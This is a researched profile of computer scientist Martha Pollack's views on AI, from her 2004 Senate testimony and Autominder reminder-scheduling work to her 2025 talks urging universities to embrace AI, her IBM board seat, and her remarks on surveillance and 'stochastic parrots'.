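On April 27, 2004, Pollack, then a professor at Michigan, testified at a US Senate hearing on technology for older people. The transcript is in the Senate Special Committee on Aging's *Assistive Technologies for Independent Aging* (2004). She brought a walker that gave directions and a mobile robot named Pearl, but she began by saying that technology could only supplement human caregiving and never would or should replace it.

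Pollack's argument was largely demographic. In her written statement to the Senate Special Committee on Aging, she cited projections that about one in five Americans would be elderly by 2030, up from one in eight in 2004. Most older people wanted to stay in their own homes. Nursing homes cost $132 billion a year, and Medicare and Medicaid paid nearly 60 percent of that. A device that kept people at home longer could make them happier and save the government money. She didn't estimate the savings, which would have been hard to do because most of the devices she described were still in laboratories.

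Pollack wanted these devices to monitor people and alert caregivers, detect cognitive decline, and guide people through daily tasks. One of her examples was COACH, a Canadian system that watched people with dementia wash their hands and prompted them when they missed a step. In a small trial with ten people, it increased the number of steps they could complete without a caregiver by 25 percent.

The walker displayed a red arrow that pointed the way to a destination such as the dining room. Senator Larry Craig, who chaired the hearing, asked how people who had forgotten the way would remember how to work the walker. Pollack replied that pictures could replace the words on the screen and that field tests were just beginning, but she conceded that the walker wouldn't be feasible after a certain point in dementia. This significantly limits her argument about costs, because people with advanced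 dementia need some of the most expensive care.

Pollack also called it a myth that older people are afraid of technology. Her evidence was an anecdote about a nursing home test in which Pearl's battery died and the residents who missed their turn were very disappointed. But people can enjoy trying a robot without wanting to use one every day. Ronald Seiler, who directed a project on assistive technology in Idaho, warned the same hearing that early studies found up to a third of purchased devices ended up unused.

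### How Autominder timed its reminders

Pollack's own main project was Autominder, a reminder program for people with failing memories. She told the senators that the reminder systems then on sale were glorified alarm clocks that went off at fixed times, though older people don't live by fixed schedules any more than younger people do.

Her example was Claire, a forgetful 80-year-old with diabetes who has to eat every four hours. If Claire has lunch at 11:15, Autominder reminds her to eat again at about 3:15. It might remind her a little earlier if her favorite television show runs from 3:00 to 3:30.

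One part of the program stored the user's plan for the day, another kept track of what she had done, and a third compared the two and decided whether to prompt her. In 2005 Pollack gave fellow AI researchers a fuller example, a morning with these rules:

- Breakfast starts between 7:00 and 8:00 and takes 20–30 minutes.
- The user takes her medicine within an hour of finishing breakfast.
- She has a bath after 7:00, which takes 30–40 minutes.
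- She finishes both breakfast and the bath by 8:30.
- Breakfast and the bath can't overlap.

Autominder turned each rule into limits on the time between two events, measured in minutes. Breakfast, for example, had to start between 420 and 480 minutes after midnight. The rule about overlapping was more complicated, because the user could do the two things in either order:

*bath start − breakfast end ≥ 0, or breakfast start − bath end ≥ 0*

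A set of rules that includes either-or choices like this is called a "disjunctive temporal problem". Whenever the user did something or let a deadline pass, Autominder added that fact and calculated which times were still possible.

Suppose she finishes breakfast at 8:00 and hasn't had her bath. She now has until 9:00 to take her medicine. The bath has to come after breakfast, last at least 30 minutes and end by 8:30, so it must run from 8:00 to 8:30, which an alarm clock couldn't calculate.

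Autominder still had to decide when to interrupt its user. Reminding her of everything as early as possible would ensure she knew her schedule but would also infuriate her. Pollack wanted the program to balance four goals: keeping the user aware of her plans, keeping her and her caregiver satisfied, not making her day less efficient, and not making her rely too much on reminders.

Autominder therefore began with a draft that had a reminder for every activity at its earliest possible time, then tried changing it. It could delete a reminder for an unimportant activity she rarely forgot, or move one to the time when she usually did the activity. It could also spread eight reminders to drink water across the day instead of giving them all in a row. The program scored each new draft on factors such as the number, timing and spacing of the reminders. It kept the best one and repeated the process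 until the score was high enough or her plans changed.

In the breakfast example, the draft would remind her about her medicine at 8:00. If she usually took it at around 8:20, Autominder could wait until then, and she would still have 40 minutes left. If she took it at 8:10 without help, Autominder wouldn't need to remind her.

### Dependence, privacy and evaluation

Pollack worried that people who relied too much on a reminder system would become less independent, which would defeat the system's purpose. Autominder's scoring could address this only roughly. Fewer reminders presumably mean less reliance, but counting reminders doesn't measure whether someone is losing the habit of remembering.

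She also acknowledged that good rules were very hard to write by hand and did not change as a user's memory got worse. Her group was trying reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own choices, but by 2005 it had tested this only in simulation.

Pollack told the senators that systems that watch people's everyday activities raise crucial privacy concerns, which both technology and policy had to address. She didn't propose specific safeguards. Lydia Lundberg, who owned a care home in Oregon, then gave a live demonstration that illustrated the problem. From the hearing room in Washington, Lundberg showed the senators which room a resident was in, how long the resident had been there, who had visited and how restlessly the resident had slept months earlier.

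Eric Dishman of Intel said that older people wanted to choose for themselves who saw their data. He acknowledged that letting them choose works only while they are still able to. Many of the people Pollack wanted to help would eventually lose that ability.

Pollack's most concrete request was for research money. She said the work fell between two federal agencies, because the National Science Foundation didn't fund clinical trials and the National Institutes of Health had traditionally not funded computer science, and she suggested a joint program. She stood to benefit from one herself, but Dishman had heard the same complaint from other researchers.

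By 2005 there was little evidence that Autominder helped anyone. Pollack's group had run preliminary field tests with older adults and people with brain injuries, but had not completed a systematic study of whether it worked. The versions tested had no sensors, so users had to tap a screen when they finished an activity, which people with memory problems might forget to do. Pollack described this as temporary.

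Sensors would not have solved the problem right away. Another group had built a glove that detected tagged household objects and used them to guess what the wearer was doing. In early tests, its guesses were right 88 percent of the time, but it caught only 73 percent of the activities. A reminder program with the same miss rate could fail to notice that a forgetful person had taken a pill and prompt them to take a second dose.

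### From the AAAI presidency to Cornell

The search found no interview, talk or article by Pollack on AI and society from her time as AAAI president. But it mainly covered AAAI's own material, so she may have discussed the subject in the press or at Michigan.

The search for this report also found no statement by Pollack on AI's benefits or dangers from her years at Cornell, from 2017 to 2024. The student newspaper, The Cornell Daily Sun, published long interviews with her in 2019 (*The Sun Interviews Martha Pollack*) and 2023 (*Sun Exclusive*). Their introductions mention topics such as mental health, Cornell Tech and free speech, but not AI, although it may have come up in the conversations. Pollack was an AI researcher running a major university when ChatGPT came out in 2022, so it would be surprising if she had said nothing about it. Cornell's AI policies don't necessarily reflect her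 personal opinion.

While at Cornell, Pollack also acquired a financial connection to the AI industry. IBM (2018) announced on December 11, 2018, that she would join its board of directors in February 2019. She is still on the board, according to IBM's *Martha E. Pollack*, a profile based on the company's 2026 proxy statement. IBM sells AI products, so it stands to gain when organizations, including universities, adopt AI.

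Within days of the appointment taking effect, student columnists DeMassa and Delgado (2019) raised concerns about it in *Why Martha Pollack's New Position Needs Scrutiny*. They accepted that it might help Cornell in New York's technology industry, but questioned whether a university president should also have an obligation to satisfy IBM's shareholders.

There's no evidence that the board seat has changed what Pollack says about AI, and she was enthusiastic about AI long before she joined. But readers should know about the seat when she advises universities to embrace AI. The University of Michigan disclosed it in her biography for a November 2025 panel, but the student newspaper's report of her April 2025 talk at Dartmouth didn't mention it.

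### The 2025 talk at Dartmouth

Pollack spoke about AI and universities at Dartmouth on April 21, 2025, to about 60 people. Phil Hanlon, a former Dartmouth president, moderated. The fullest account is *Former Cornell president Martha Pollack ’79 urges universities to embrace artificial intelligence*, an article in the student newspaper, The Dartmouth. The talk was recorded, according to Dartmouth College's *AI and the Mission of Higher Education* (2025), but that page has no transcript, so this report relies on the newspaper for her exact words.

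Pollack argued that embracing AI could help universities win back public trust. She wanted them to teach students about AI, use it in the classroom, and use it to run more efficiently. She said students had to learn both how to use it well and when not to use it. She mentioned law professors who had chatbots simulate a jury's reactions, and teachers who used language models to produce feedback. The newspaper doesn't report any evidence from her that students learned more as a result.

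She also said that universities would risk "pricing ourselves out of the market" if, to use her illustrative numbers, an education from AI cost 50 cents and one from Dartmouth cost $50.

Whether this would ruin a college depends on whether students see the two as substitutes. Pollack gave a reason they might not. She said people are social animals who go to a bar for the company more than the beer. She thought the same was true of a campus, and that the relationship between students and professors would remain central even if AI took over some of the faculty's work.

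These two arguments are compatible, since some students will pay a lot for company and others can't afford to. But they make her plan harder to carry out. Professors' time is expensive, so a university that protects it can't bring its costs close to the price of a chatbot. More efficient administration would help, but it probably wouldn't cut costs a hundredfold.

When asked what worried her most about AI, Pollack named authoritarian surveillance. "AI brings the emperor closer," she said, probably alluding to a Chinese saying that the emperor is far away, which means that a distant ruler can't control everything. AI could change that because a government that can already collect huge numbers of messages and camera images no longer needs a person to review each one. In 2004 she had worried about the privacy of people whose relatives and caregivers monitored them. A hostile government is much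 more dangerous than those observers, and password-protecting the data wouldn't keep it out.

Pollack finished by calling on faculty to lead discussions of AI's ethical and cultural effects. She thought this was a moment for the humanities to shine, because AI raised the question of what it means to be human or humane, but she wanted "deep, rigorous thought, not just critique".

### Scale and "stochastic parrots"

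Pollack attributed recent progress in AI mainly to scale. She said researchers had far more computing power, storage and data than before, and that the internet itself worked as a massive sensor. This matches the later AI100 panel's account of generative AI, although better methods mattered too. It also fits her work on Autominder, where her group had found it very hard to write good rules by hand and had begun to look at letting the program learn them.

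She cited the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argues that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat attempts to build human knowledge into machines. The newspaper then quotes her as saying that people should stop looking for simple ways to think about the contents of minds. That sentence appears nearly word for word in Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", so she was probably quoting him.

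The newspaper's next sentence contains her most debatable reported statement: "These things are just stochastic parrots — and yet, they're astonishingly good at it." The phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender and three colleagues. It means programs that string words together according to the statistics of how people have used them, without reference to their meaning.

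"Just stochastic parrots" looks like the wrong description of what language models can do by late 2026, given the security flaws that AI systems have found in code. To find a flaw that programmers have missed, a model has to correctly predict what the code will do in a situation they didn't anticipate. It can't do that by repeating what people have already written about the code, and fluent prose won't help if the flaw isn't there. Developers also train models in ways that go beyond imitating text, such as rewarding them for solving math and programming problems correctly.

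The best defense of Pollack is that she was describing how the models work and did not mean to play down what they can do. They still produce text a piece at a time by choosing from likely continuations, and she called them astonishingly good in the same remark. Finding a flaw in a program also doesn't prove that a model understands the program as a person would. Researchers and philosophers still disagree about what such understanding requires.

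This is a decent defense of the remark, but it leaves "parrot" with very little meaning. If a parrot can find security flaws that experts missed, calling a model a parrot doesn't help anyone predict where it will fail. It also fits badly with Sutton's warning, since "stochastic parrots" is a very simple way to think about something complicated. The newspaper may have joined remarks that were further apart in the talk, or left out a qualification.

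Pollack wanted universities to use chatbots, so she clearly didn't draw Bender's conclusions from the phrase. Bender argued against chatbots in universities that November in *How AI Is Changing Higher Education* (2025), a forum of fifteen scholars in The Chronicle of Higher Education.

### Her latest remarks and the question of control

The latest statement found in the search is from a panel at the University of Michigan on November 13, 2025 (University of Michigan, *Innovation Insights*, 2025). Pollack read a passage in which Socrates worried that writing would damage memory, and compared this with current fears about AI in education. According to the University of Michigan's *Time for Reinvention*, she said AI would affect the need for higher education but "not obviate" it. She thought universities were the perfect place to deal with AI's risks and opportunities.

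The comparison is a useful reminder that educated people have been wrong about new technology before, but it's a weak argument about AI. A chatbot, unlike writing, can produce an essay without the student having any thoughts to record. Socrates was also partly right, since people who can look things up have less reason to memorize them. Pollack's case for universities would be stronger if it rested on what students still need to learn for themselves. She had touched on this at Dartmouth when she said students should know when not to use AI.

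The search found no public position from Pollack on whether people could lose control of AI or whether AI could cause human extinction. She may have addressed these questions, since the search didn't target them.

Her answer at Dartmouth is the closest thing to evidence of her view on loss of control. When someone asked what concerned her most, she named not loss of control but surveillance, a danger that comes from people using AI that does what they want. This suggests which risk worried her most in April 2025, but she may have thought loss of control unlikely, thought it serious but less urgent, or had no firm opinion.
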